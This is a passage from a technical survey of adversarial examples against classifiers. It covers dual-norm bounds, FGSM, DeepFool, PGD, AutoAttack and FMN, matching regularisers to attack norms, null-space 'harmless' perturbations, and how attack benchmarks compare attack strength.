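The dual norm also explains why an ℓ∞ budget that looks small can change the score a lot. If a linear classifier of 784-pixel images has weights that are all 0.1 or −0.1, a budget of 0.25 can lower the score by up to 19.6 under ℓ∞, but by only 0.7 under ℓ2 and 0.025 under ℓ1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even simple classifiers can be vulnerable, because the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows in proportion to the number of features if the average absolute weight stays the same. They tested logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, on handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after the best ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.25. The perturbation was the sign pattern of the weights, and a human observer would not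 recognize it as related to 3s or 7s.

### Linearised attacks on neural networks

The score of a neural network is not linear, but an attacker can approximate it near x by a linear function:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

The gradient ∇g(x), which gives the rate at which the score rises with each feature, takes the place of w in the linear approximation. Every result for linear classifiers then gives an attack on this approximation.

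Goodfellow and colleagues applied the fixed-budget version to the training loss J, which the attacker wants to raise. Under ℓ∞, the best step is

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It requires only one gradient computation, so it is fast enough to use during training. For logistic regression it is exact, because the loss always rises when the margin falls. With a budget of 0.25, the same step also made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also describes the method as Hölder's inequality applied to a linearised network.

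DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the minimum-norm version. With two classes and the ℓ2 norm, its step is

δ = −g(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂²,

which would bring the score to zero if the network were linear. DeepFool then computes a new gradient at the changed input and repeats the step until the prediction changes. Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, it finally makes the total perturbation 2% larger. With more classes, it moves at each step towards the nearest boundary of the linearised network.

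Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a range of image networks and found that DeepFool's perturbations were often about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Part of this gap comes from how they compared the attacks. They measured both in ℓ2, although the sign step is designed for ℓ∞. They also gave the sign method one budget for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool could stop earlier on easy images.

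For a network, the ratio g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖_q estimates the minimum distance to the decision boundary, and Balda and colleagues propose its average as a measure of robustness. The estimate can be too large or too small, as in the following two examples, where the input is a single feature x that starts at 0.5. The score 0.75 − x² starts at 0.5 with a slope of −1, so the estimate is 0.5. But the score falls faster as x rises and reaches zero at x = 0.866, a distance of only 0.366. DeepFool would stop after one step and return a perturbation that is 37% too large, even before adding its final 2%. The score (1 − x)² − 0.04 also starts with a slope of −1 but flattens out, so the estimate is 0.21 while the true distance is 0.3. Repeating the step helps in this case, and three steps bring x to 0.7995, just short of the boundary at 0.8.

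Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, note that a network with ReLU units is linear, apart from a constant, as long as the same units remain active. The linear approximation is therefore exact if the same units are active at x and x + δ. Once a unit switches on or off, the gradient can change.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, checked whether real attacks stay within one linear region. Their algorithm finds every point on the straight line between two inputs where the network switches from one linear function to another. Several image networks switched functions along the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign example, and did so more often than along random directions. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that a core assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation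 was false. Their result rules out exact linearity along the attack, but it is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, since a network can switch many times while its slope changes very little.

### Matching the training penalty to the attack

An attack can lower the score by ε‖w‖_q, so a natural defence is to keep ‖w‖_q small during training. Practitioners often do this by adding a regulariser, a penalty on large weights, to the training loss. The matching penalty for an ℓ∞ attack is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which tends to set many weights to zero. For an ℓ1 attack it is the ℓ∞ norm, which tends to give the weights similar absolute values, and for an ℓ2 attack it is the ℓ2 norm.

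The four-feature input shows the difference. Each classifier below gives it a score of 1.2, with b adjusted where necessary.

| Weights | Smallest ℓ∞ attack | Smallest ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −2, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (2, −2, 2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Concentrating the weight on one feature doubles the ℓ∞ distance, and spreading it evenly increases the ℓ1 distance by half. Shrinking all the weights and b by the same factor doesn't change the minimum distances, so the penalty on the weights helps only when combined with a loss that penalizes scores that are too low.

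For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what training on the worst ℓ∞ perturbation means. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the usual loss is ln(1 + exp(−y·g(x))), and the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·g(x))).

The attack thus subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin of each example. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty adds the norm to the total loss, so it keeps shrinking the weights even when every example has a large margin, whereas the norm's effect on the worst-case loss fades as the margins grow. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%.

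An ordinary penalty does correspond exactly to a different kind of attack. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) builds on a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor about support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). In the theorem, the attacker has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, training against this attacker is equivalent to adding c‖w‖_q to the total hinge loss.

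Using an amount u of the budget c on one example raises its loss by at most u‖w‖_q, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖_q. The attacker reaches this bound by using the whole budget on an example whose loss is already positive, and at least one such example always exists when the classes overlap. A real evasion attacker has a separate budget for each input, so the theorem supports the choice of norm but does not guarantee robustness at a particular ε.

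### Early experiments with sparse and even weights

Demontis and colleagues tested the match on SVMs with five regularisers: ℓ2 (the standard SVM), ℓ∞, ℓ1, the elastic net (ℓ1 combined with ℓ2), and one they introduced and called octagonal, which combines ℓ1 with ℓ∞ to get fairly even weights while still setting some to zero. The attacker had full knowledge of each classifier.

The experiments used spam messages with 200 yes-or-no word features, PDF files with 114 keyword counts, and images of the digits 8 and 9. From each dataset, the researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, trained on half and tested on the rest, and repeated this five times. In the spam and PDF tests, the attacker aimed to change few features, which is close to an ℓ1 attack. The spammer could add or remove words, while the PDF attacker could only add keywords.

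The SVM with the ℓ∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly in both tests, as the dual norm predicts. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure and had many more zero weights. On the digits, Demontis and colleagues compared an ℓ1 attack of 2,000 grey levels, enough to turn about eight black pixels white, with an ℓ2 attack of 250 grey levels. The ℓ∞ and octagonal SVMs resisted the ℓ1 attack better, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs resisted the ℓ2 attack better.

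The spam and PDF results are stronger evidence than the digit comparison, which shows the attacks on a single image of a 9. But in the spam and PDF tests, Demontis and colleagues chose the training settings with a criterion that rewarded evenly spread weights and zero weights as well as accuracy. Because this tuned the classifiers partly for security, the results don't show the effect of the penalty alone.

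Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, challenged earlier findings that using fewer features makes a classifier easier to evade. They trained logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty on images of the digits 7 and 9 (784 pixels), ransomware (232 features) and malicious PDF files (114 features). The penalty selects features by setting the other weights to zero, and they varied its strength. They estimated the minimum distance needed for evasion by running a gradient attack at different perturbation budgets.

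On the digits, the ℓ1 distance was about three times as large for the classifier with all 784 features as for one with 10. The ℓ2 distance changed little, except for a drop at 10 features. The ℓ∞ distance was ten times as large with 10 features as with all 784. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite for ℓ∞, but it contradicts the paper's other results.) This pattern fits the dual-norm account, since an ℓ1 penalty protects against ℓ∞ attacks but can leave a classifier more exposed to ℓ1 attacks.

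Bao and colleagues nevertheless concluded that feature selection improves security under all three norms. They divided each distance by f^(1/p), where f is the number of features the classifier uses. This expresses the distance as a share of the largest possible ℓp size when every feature lies in [0,1]. On this scale, the classifier with 10 features was 4 times as robust as the one with 784 under ℓ1, 7 times under ℓ2 and 10 times under ℓ∞, but about 4.5% less accurate. The ℓ1 figures are inconsistent, because if the unscaled distance falls to a third while the number of features falls from 784 to 10, the scaled distance should rise about 26 times, not 4.

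Whether the scaling makes sense depends on what makes the attack difficult. Changing three words is no easier for a spammer when the filter also reads 700 others. Bao and colleagues argue that attacks on fewer features are easier to detect, because the attacked inputs differ more from normal ones on a statistical measure of distance. But the distance between two sets of normal inputs on that measure grew at roughly the same rate, so the attacks did not stand out more in relative terms. The unscaled distances are therefore the better guide when each change makes the attack harder.

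More recent theory shows that the matching penalty is not always the best choice. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors of adversarially trained linear classifiers with independent, normally distributed features and very large numbers of both features and examples. Against ℓ∞ attacks, an ℓ1 penalty beat an ℓ2 penalty when data were scarce and the budget was large. With very little data, the ℓ1 penalty did better because it left fewer correctly classified inputs close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push across.

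Vilucchio and colleagues also varied the penalty continuously, using the sum of |wᵢ|^r with r between 1 and 2. With as many examples as features, r = 2 gave the lowest error without an attack, and the r that gave the lowest error under attack fell smoothly towards 1 as the ℓ∞ budget grew. The dual norm gives the exact damage an attack can do to a fixed linear classifier, but the best training penalty also depends on the data and the size of the budget.

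## Why some perturbed features leave the output unchanged

Part of a perturbation may have no effect on the classifier's output, even when the attack succeeds. For a linear layer, we can identify these changes exactly using linear algebra. Whether they count toward the limit on the perturbation's size depends on the norm used to measure it.

### Features, directions and dispensable changes

A no-effect feature is one that can change without changing the output when the other features are held fixed. The fourth feature of the earlier linear classifier is an example, because its weight is zero. That classifier's score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.1, which is 1.2 for the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

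A no-effect direction is a combination of changes whose effects cancel. For this classifier, (2, 3, 0, 0) is one such direction. Raising the first feature by 0.2 adds 0.6 to the score and raising the second by 0.3 subtracts 0.6, so the score stays the same.

An attacker can sometimes undo a change that affects the output and still succeed. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, the best attack lowers the first and third features by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35, which brings the score to −0.9. Restoring only the third feature gives −0.55 and restoring only the second gives −0.2, so the attack still succeeds in both cases. Restoring both gives 0.15, and the attack fails. Whether the attacker can undo a change depends on the other changes and on how far past the boundary the attack goes. The fourth feature, in contrast, has no effect in any attack on this classifier.

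### Free changes and wasted changes

The smallest attacks on this input bring the score exactly to zero. If the attacker also changes the fourth feature by 0.2, either the perturbation grows or the attacker must change the other features less to keep it the same size.

| Norm | Smallest size | Size with the extra change | Best score with the extra change at the original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
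| ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under ℓ∞, each feature has its own limit, so changing the fourth feature doesn't restrict changes to the others. It can move by any amount from −0.2 to 0.2, so there are infinitely many best attacks. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the features share one limit, so changing the fourth feature leaves less room to change the features that affect the score. Small changes use much less of that limit under ℓ2, because it adds up squares. A change of 0.05 in the fourth feature would leave the score at 0.015 under ℓ2 but at 0.15 under ℓ1. Under an ℓ0 limit, any change to the fourth feature uses up one of the permitted changes.

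The best ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier fixes the change in every feature with a nonzero weight, so only features with zero weight can still vary within the limit. Changing several nonzero-weight features together can leave the output unchanged, but it breaks the limit. For example, adding any nonzero multiple of the no-effect direction (2, 3, 0, 0) to the best attack, (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0), changes the first or second feature by more than the allowed 0.2.

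Gao, Wang and colleagues note in *DeepCloak* (2017) that the fast gradient sign method changes every feature by the same amount because it ignores the size of each gradient. If the fourth weight were 0.001 instead of zero, a step with ε = 0.2 would move the fourth feature as far as the first, but the change to the fourth would lower the score by only 0.0002, compared with 0.6 for the first. The sign step is still the best choice for a linear classifier. An ℓ2 step would move the fourth feature only 1/3,000 as far as the first.

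In a neural network, a feature's near-zero gradient can change sign once the other features change, and a full step in that feature may then slightly hinder the attack. Attacks that start from a random point also leave a random change in every feature that has no effect on the output, because a zero gradient never moves the feature back. So a large change in a feature is poor evidence that the feature matters, although only experiments can show how much of the perturbation budget real attacks waste.

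### The null space of a linear layer

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, describe all the no-effect changes for a linear layer, which they call harmless perturbations. The layer computes m outputs Ax from n inputs, where A is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns. Since A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ, the perturbation has no effect exactly when Aδ = 0. The perturbations that satisfy this condition form the null space of A. Its dimension, the number of independent directions it contains, is

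n − rank(A),

where the rank is the number of independent rows.

For the four-feature classifier, A is the single row (3, −2, 1, 0). Its rank is 1, so the null space has three dimensions. Every perturbation that leaves the output unchanged is a linear combination of (0, 0, 0, 1), (2, 3, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −3, 0). A linear classifier that computes 10 class scores from the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has a null space of at least 3,062 dimensions. The classifier may still be easy to fool, because an attacker needs only one direction that lowers the margin.

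If a perturbation δ lies in the null space of the first layer's weight matrix A, so that Aδ = 0, the later layers receive the same values as before, and the network's output doesn't change for any input, however large the perturbation is. If the columns of A are linearly independent (full column rank), only the zero perturbation satisfies Aδ = 0. This requires the layer to have at least as many outputs as inputs. Having more outputs doesn't guarantee it, because a feature with zero weight in every output has no effect however many outputs there are.

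Image networks often start with a layer that has more outputs than inputs. The standard first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, applies 64 filters. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, these would turn the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 64 × 16 × 16 = 16,384 outputs.

### What later layers discard

Later layers can discard changes that the first layer passes on. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is at or below zero, so changes within that range have no effect on its output. Suppose a network adds the term −2 · max(0, x₄ − 0.8) to the score of the four-feature classifier. The fourth feature starts at 0.5, so under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 it can reach only 0.7 and still has no effect. Under a budget of 0.5, the attacker can raise it to 1 and lower the score by 0.4. A sign step from the original input leaves x₄ unchanged because the gradient with respect to x₄ is zero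 there. A zero gradient at x therefore doesn't prove that a feature has no effect within the budget.

Chen and colleagues derive similar rules for other common layers. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its mean, so changes that add up to zero within a block have no effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a block, so the others can rise to that value without effect. Adding the same constant to every class score doesn't change the output of softmax. With functions such as the sigmoid and leaky ReLU, any change to the input changes the output.

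If a ReLU network has fewer class scores than input features, some small changes to the input always leave every score unchanged. For a CIFAR-10 image, a 10-by-3,072 matrix determines how the 10 scores respond to changes in the 3,072 features while the same units stay active. Small changes in at least 3,062 independent directions therefore have no effect on the scores, even if the first layer has full column rank. These directions can differ from image to image, and changes along them can affect the scores once they are large enough to switch a unit on or off.

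Too little training data can also create directions in which changing the input doesn't affect the output. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (Rocks and Mehta, 2021) studies linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. In the simplest version, the fitted weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, so a change at right angles to all of those inputs leaves the prediction the same. With 500 training examples and 3,072 features, there are at least 2,572 independent directions of this kind.

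Rocks and Mehta call these directions "invariant" and the remaining ones "adversarial". But in their simulation, predictions along the adversarial directions tended to change when the true values did, which is often what a good model should do. They left open whether their account extends to classification and deep networks.

### Effective and ineffective parts

Chen and colleagues split any perturbation into an ineffective part, which lies in the layer's null space, and an effective part at right angles to it. Only the effective part changes the layer's output. Among all perturbations that change the output in the same way, the one with no ineffective part has the smallest ℓ2 norm, by Pythagoras' theorem.

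For the best ℓ∞ attack on the four-feature classifier, the split is

(−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0) = (−0.257, 0.171, −0.086, 0) + (0.057, 0.029, −0.114, 0).

The effective part alone is the best ℓ2 attack. Dropping the ineffective part reduces the ℓ2 size from 0.35 to 0.32 but raises the ℓ∞ size from 0.2 to 0.257. The best ℓ1 attack, (−0.4, 0, 0, 0), has the same effective part, but its ℓ1 size is 0.4, compared with 0.51 for the effective part alone. The ineffective part thus only adds to the ℓ2 size, but it can reduce the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ size of the whole perturbation.

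### Tests on CIFAR-10

To test the theorem on images, Chen and colleagues had to alter the networks. They replaced the first layer of ResNet-50 with a layer of 10 filters followed by one of 64. The 10 filters map 3,072 inputs to 2,560 outputs, which leaves a null space of 512 dimensions. Chen and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations with a 20-step gradient attack and ε = 8/255, kept only the ineffective part, and rescaled it to different ℓ∞ sizes. The table shows the root-mean-square change in the network's outputs.

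| Perturbation | ε | 8ε | 32ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the null space | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.0105 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 1.79 | 5.00 |
| Adversarial | 6.20 | 5.61 | 11.27 |

Differences near 10⁻¹⁵ are rounding errors. Since the theorem guarantees a change of exactly zero, the first row mainly confirms that the researchers computed the null space correctly. At 32ε, the largest change is slightly more than a pixel's whole range, so the perturbed images are not valid inputs.

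Another experiment made each image as different as possible from the original, using a penalty to keep pixel values in range. These changes did not affect the network's accuracy, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced it by 32.46%. Changes this large may alter what a person sees in the image, which is a separate problem from evasion.

The "least harmful" row is more relevant to ordinary networks. When a layer has full column rank, the least harmful perturbation lies in the direction that changes the layer's output least for a given ℓ2 size. Its effect grew roughly in proportion to its size, but even at 32ε it was only about a thousandth of the adversarial perturbation's effect. A network without a linear null space can therefore be almost insensitive to some large changes.

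Different networks usually have different null spaces. Chen and colleagues took perturbations from one network's null space and magnified them by a factor of 16. That network's outputs stayed the same, but a second network's outputs changed significantly. An attacker who works on a substitute classifier therefore cannot assume that a change with no effect on the substitute will have no effect on the real classifier.

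### Do unnecessary features cause vulnerability?

Some researchers have blamed vulnerability on features that a classifier uses but does not need. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, compared a classifier with an oracle, such as a human viewer, and concluded that a single unnecessary feature can make the classifier vulnerable. Gao and colleagues illustrate the argument with a linear classifier that has two features. People label the inputs by only one, but the classifier uses both, so an attacker can push an input across the boundary along the extra feature without changing the true label.

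An unnecessary feature in this sense is irrelevant to the true label, but unlike a no-effect feature, it has a nonzero weight in the classifier. Suppose the fourth feature is 0.5 in all natural data. Adding 10(x₄ − 0.5) to the score of the four-feature classifier leaves accuracy on natural data unchanged, but shrinks the smallest ℓ∞ attack on the example input from 0.2 to 1.2/16 = 0.075. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) similarly identifies fully connected layers in image classifiers as vulnerable when they respond strongly to components that vary little in the data.

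Unnecessary features can therefore cause vulnerability, but it is less clear how much of trained networks' vulnerability they explain. Gao and colleagues tried to remove such features. They ran training images and their attacked versions through a network, measured how much each value entering the final layer changed, and zeroed the values that changed most. In a residual network with 256 such values, zeroing 1% of them raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 29.6% to 39.2% and lowered accuracy on the original images from 94.3% to 93.7%. In three other networks, zeroing 1% raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

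These results are weak evidence for the explanation. The mask removes the values that the attack changes most, which may include some that the task requires. When Gao and colleagues masked 2% of the values in the residual network, accuracy on the original images fell to 91.3%, so some of those values were useful. They also tested only the fast gradient sign method, and a stronger attack on the masked network might have exploited the remaining values.

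Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, claim that adversarial examples can't exist without redundancy. They start with a small network that checks whether two yes-or-no inputs are equal, then add a third input that doesn't affect the correct answer. They try weights of −1, 0 and 1 on the third input's two connections, and the network is always right only when both weights are zero.

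Their theorem concerns the features that a network extracts before its final decision. If these features keep all the information about the true label and the classifier has adversarial examples, then according to their theorem, other features could keep the same information with lower entropy (the average number of bits needed to record them). Their proof replaces the features of each adversarial example with those of a normal one. They assume without argument that this loses no information about the label, and that adversarial examples are common enough in the data to affect the entropy.

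A classifier with one feature shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the feature is 1 for every malicious file and 0 for every legitimate one, and the two kinds are equally common. The feature has one bit of entropy, the least that can separate the classes, so nothing is redundant. If the classifier labels a file malicious only when the feature is above 0.95, it classifies every file in the data correctly. But because the threshold is badly placed, an attacker can evade the classifier by lowering the feature from 1 to 0.9.

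The experiments in *One Bit Matters* don't close this gap. Attacked images were harder to compress than the originals, but the difference was sometimes tiny. On CIFAR-10, the average compressed size rose from 741.36 bytes to 872.40 after the fast gradient sign method, but only to 741.56 after Carlini and Wagner's attack. Networks trained on a larger share of adversarial examples resisted attacks better and had final features with lower entropy. However, the training may have caused both, so the correlation does not show that lower entropy made the networks robust.

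Attackers can also exploit features that help the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes features that predict the label in ordinary data but stop predicting it under an allowed perturbation. In one experiment, a classifier trained on adversarially perturbed images whose labels looked wrong to people was still accurate on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes. This explanation isn't complete either, because the paper cites adversarial examples constructed by Nakkiran that don't exploit such features.

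Using too few features can also be a weakness. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024) attributes fragility to networks' use of only a subset or a compressed version of the available features. It shows that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible.

Suppose 100 features all equal 1 for malicious files and −1 for legitimate ones. If a classifier uses only one of them, a malicious file's minimum distance to the decision boundary is 1 in every norm. If it adds up all 100, the distance is 10 under ℓ2 and 100 under ℓ1, but still 1 under ℓ∞. Extra copies of a useful signal therefore make ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks harder, while putting weight on a feature without any signal can only help the attacker. Researchers call both kinds of feature "redundant", which partly explains why they reach opposite conclusions about whether redundant features help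 the attacker.

### Perturbation size and attack strength

Two perturbations of the same ℓ∞ size can have very different effects. On the original four-feature classifier, (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0) lowers the score by 1.2, while (0, 0, 0, 0.2) leaves it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues conclude that magnitude is not the decisive factor in an attack. They are right about individual perturbations, because an attacker can add large no-effect changes to a successful perturbation without altering the output. The budget still matters, since no perturbation smaller than the minimum distance causes an error. The size of the effective part doesn't reliably predict a perturbation's influence on the output either, because a layer can amplify some directions far more than others. The least harmful perturbation has almost no influence, even though all of it counts as effective.

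Changes that don't affect the output can also distort comparisons when a tester measures an attack in a norm it wasn't designed for. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to 100 of its 10,000 features and ignores the rest, and an ℓ∞ attack moves every feature by 0.01. The perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 1, but moving only the 100 weighted features would have the same effect with an ℓ2 size of 0.1. To compare two attacks fairly, a tester should give them the same budget in the same norm and compare the margins they reach.

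## What attack benchmarks show about budgets and norms

A benchmark compares attacks by running them on the same classifiers and images, with the same norm and the same limit on computation. Nearly all benchmarks use image classifiers, mainly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their results depend heavily on how each attack searches for a perturbation.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. It repeats the step of the fast gradient sign method, or its counterpart for another norm, and keeps the perturbation within the budget:

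1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the feasible set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Take a step of fixed size in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm.
4. If the perturbation is now too large, replace it with the nearest one within the budget, then clip every feature to its valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete.

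The replacement in step 4 is called projection, and its effect depends on the norm. The table shows how projection changes the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0) when the budget is 0.1, or one changed feature under ℓ0.

| Norm | Projection rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | cap every change at 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| ℓ2 | shrink all changes by the same factor | (0.06, −0.08, 0) |
| ℓ1 | reduce every change by the same amount, stopping at zero | (0, −0.1, 0) |
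| ℓ0 | keep only the largest change | (0, −0.4, 0) |

The main weakness of PGD is its fixed step size. Suppose an attacker can raise a single feature by at most 0.2, and a rise of δ gives a margin of |δ − 0.13| − 0.025. Any rise between 0.105 and 0.155 then causes an error. With a step of 0.1, PGD moves to 0.1, overshoots to 0.2, and then alternates between the two. The margin is positive at both points, so the attack fails even though the budget is large enough.

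### APGD and AutoAttack

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with large steps and checks at set iterations whether the search is still making progress. If not, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. In the example, APGD would return to 0.1, take a step of 0.05 and reach 0.15, where the margin is −0.005. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, APGD also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one.

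Croce and Hein combined APGD with other attacks in an ensemble called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the current version as four attacks: untargeted APGD on cross-entropy, targeted APGD on the difference-of-logits ratio, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

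Combining attacks helps because two attacks with the same success rate can succeed on different images. If each fools 50 of 100 images, together they fool anywhere from 50 to 100. Croce and Hein also fixed all the settings in advance, so a tester cannot weaken the attack by choosing a poor step size.

### FMN and other minimum-norm attacks

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, searches for the smallest perturbation by changing the budget as it goes. Each iteration first updates the budget ε:

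- If the attack has not yet found an error, it sets ε to the current perturbation size plus m/‖∇m‖_q, the linear estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary.
- If it has found an error before but the current input is classified correctly, it raises ε by a small percentage.
- If the current input is an error, it records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far and lowers ε by a small percentage.

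FMN then takes a gradient step to lower the margin, projects the perturbation onto the new budget and clips the features to their valid range. The percentages shrink over time, so the search settles near the boundary.

For the earlier one-feature score 0.75 − x², FMN starts at x = 0.5, where the true distance to the boundary is 0.366. The linear estimate gives a budget of ε = 0.5, which causes an error. If each step is long enough to use the whole budget, and the next four changes to the budget are 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent, the budget falls to 0.35 (no error), rises to 0.42 (error), falls to 0.378 (error) and falls to 0.359 (no error). FMN keeps 0.378, which is about 3% too large. DeepFool stopped at the first estimate, which was 37% too large.

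Three other attacks often appear beside FMN in benchmarks. Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack has to run again for each trial value of c. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) also adjusts a budget during the search, but it works only under ℓ2 and always rescales the perturbation to use the whole budget. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) repeatedly approximates the decision boundary with a linear one and looks for the closest point on it. It computes a gradient for every class at each step, so it is slow when there are many classes.

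Tuning affects how these attacks compare. The FMN paper compared all four on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Mądry and colleagues. With the best settings chosen separately for each image, the median ℓ2 distances were close: 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN, 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With one setting for all images, the medians rose to 0.67, 0.66, 0.77 and 0.86, in the same order. A tester who used only Carlini and Wagner's attack with a single setting would have overestimated the median distance by at least 40%.

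### One budget or a whole curve

Minimum distances give robust accuracy at every budget, but RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust image classifiers, runs AutoAttack at only one budget per norm. For CIFAR-10, the standard budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2.

Scionis and colleagues tested how much an evaluation at a single budget can miss. They attacked 30 classifiers trained to resist attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each classifier and norm. On CIFAR-10, one classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the standard ℓ2 budget, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At larger budgets the second classifier had the higher robust accuracy, and the area under its curve of robust accuracy against budget was slightly larger.

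Such reversals were common. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some of this movement matters little in practice, because a ranking at a tiny budget mostly reflects accuracy on unperturbed images, and at a very large budget the classifiers differ on only a few images.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking classifiers by the area under the curve instead. Under ℓ∞, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier trails two others by about one percentage point at a budget of 8/255. Using the area avoids choosing a single budget, but it gives robustness at large budgets as much weight as robustness at small ones, even if a viewer would easily notice the large perturbations. Like an average distance, the area can also hide differences that matter at a particular budget.

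### How far attacks fall short

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measures the quality of an attack by comparing its results with the best result from any attack tested. The study ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks in more than 800 configurations. Its software counts every forward and backward pass through the network as a query and stops an attack that exceeds the query limit. It also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the run, whereas many attack libraries return only the last one.

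Their score, called optimality, compares areas under robustness curves. If the classifier labels all the original images correctly, the score equals

Σᵢ (ε₀ − min(dᵢ, ε₀)) / Σᵢ (ε₀ − dᵢ*),

where dᵢ is the distance the attack finds for image i, dᵢ* is the smallest distance that any attack finds, and ε₀ is the largest of these smallest distances. Suppose the smallest known distances for three images are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and an attack finds 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its optimality is 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

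In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a few attacks, including APGD and the minimum-norm attacks DDN and PDPGD, consistently came close to the best known result on nine networks. But the implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

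A weak attack can overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a classifier by a large factor. In tests of FMN, the median ℓ1 distance for one digit classifier trained for ℓ∞ robustness was 109.4 with FAB but only 1.96 with FMN. Both attacks used settings tuned for each image, so poor tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that adapts its budget as FMN does. They started with no attacks and repeatedly added the queries that most improved optimality per query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. They chose the ensembles on 17 classifiers and tested them on the other 13. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on those 13.

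| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, ensemble | Mean robust accuracy with the ensemble, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.2 points higher |

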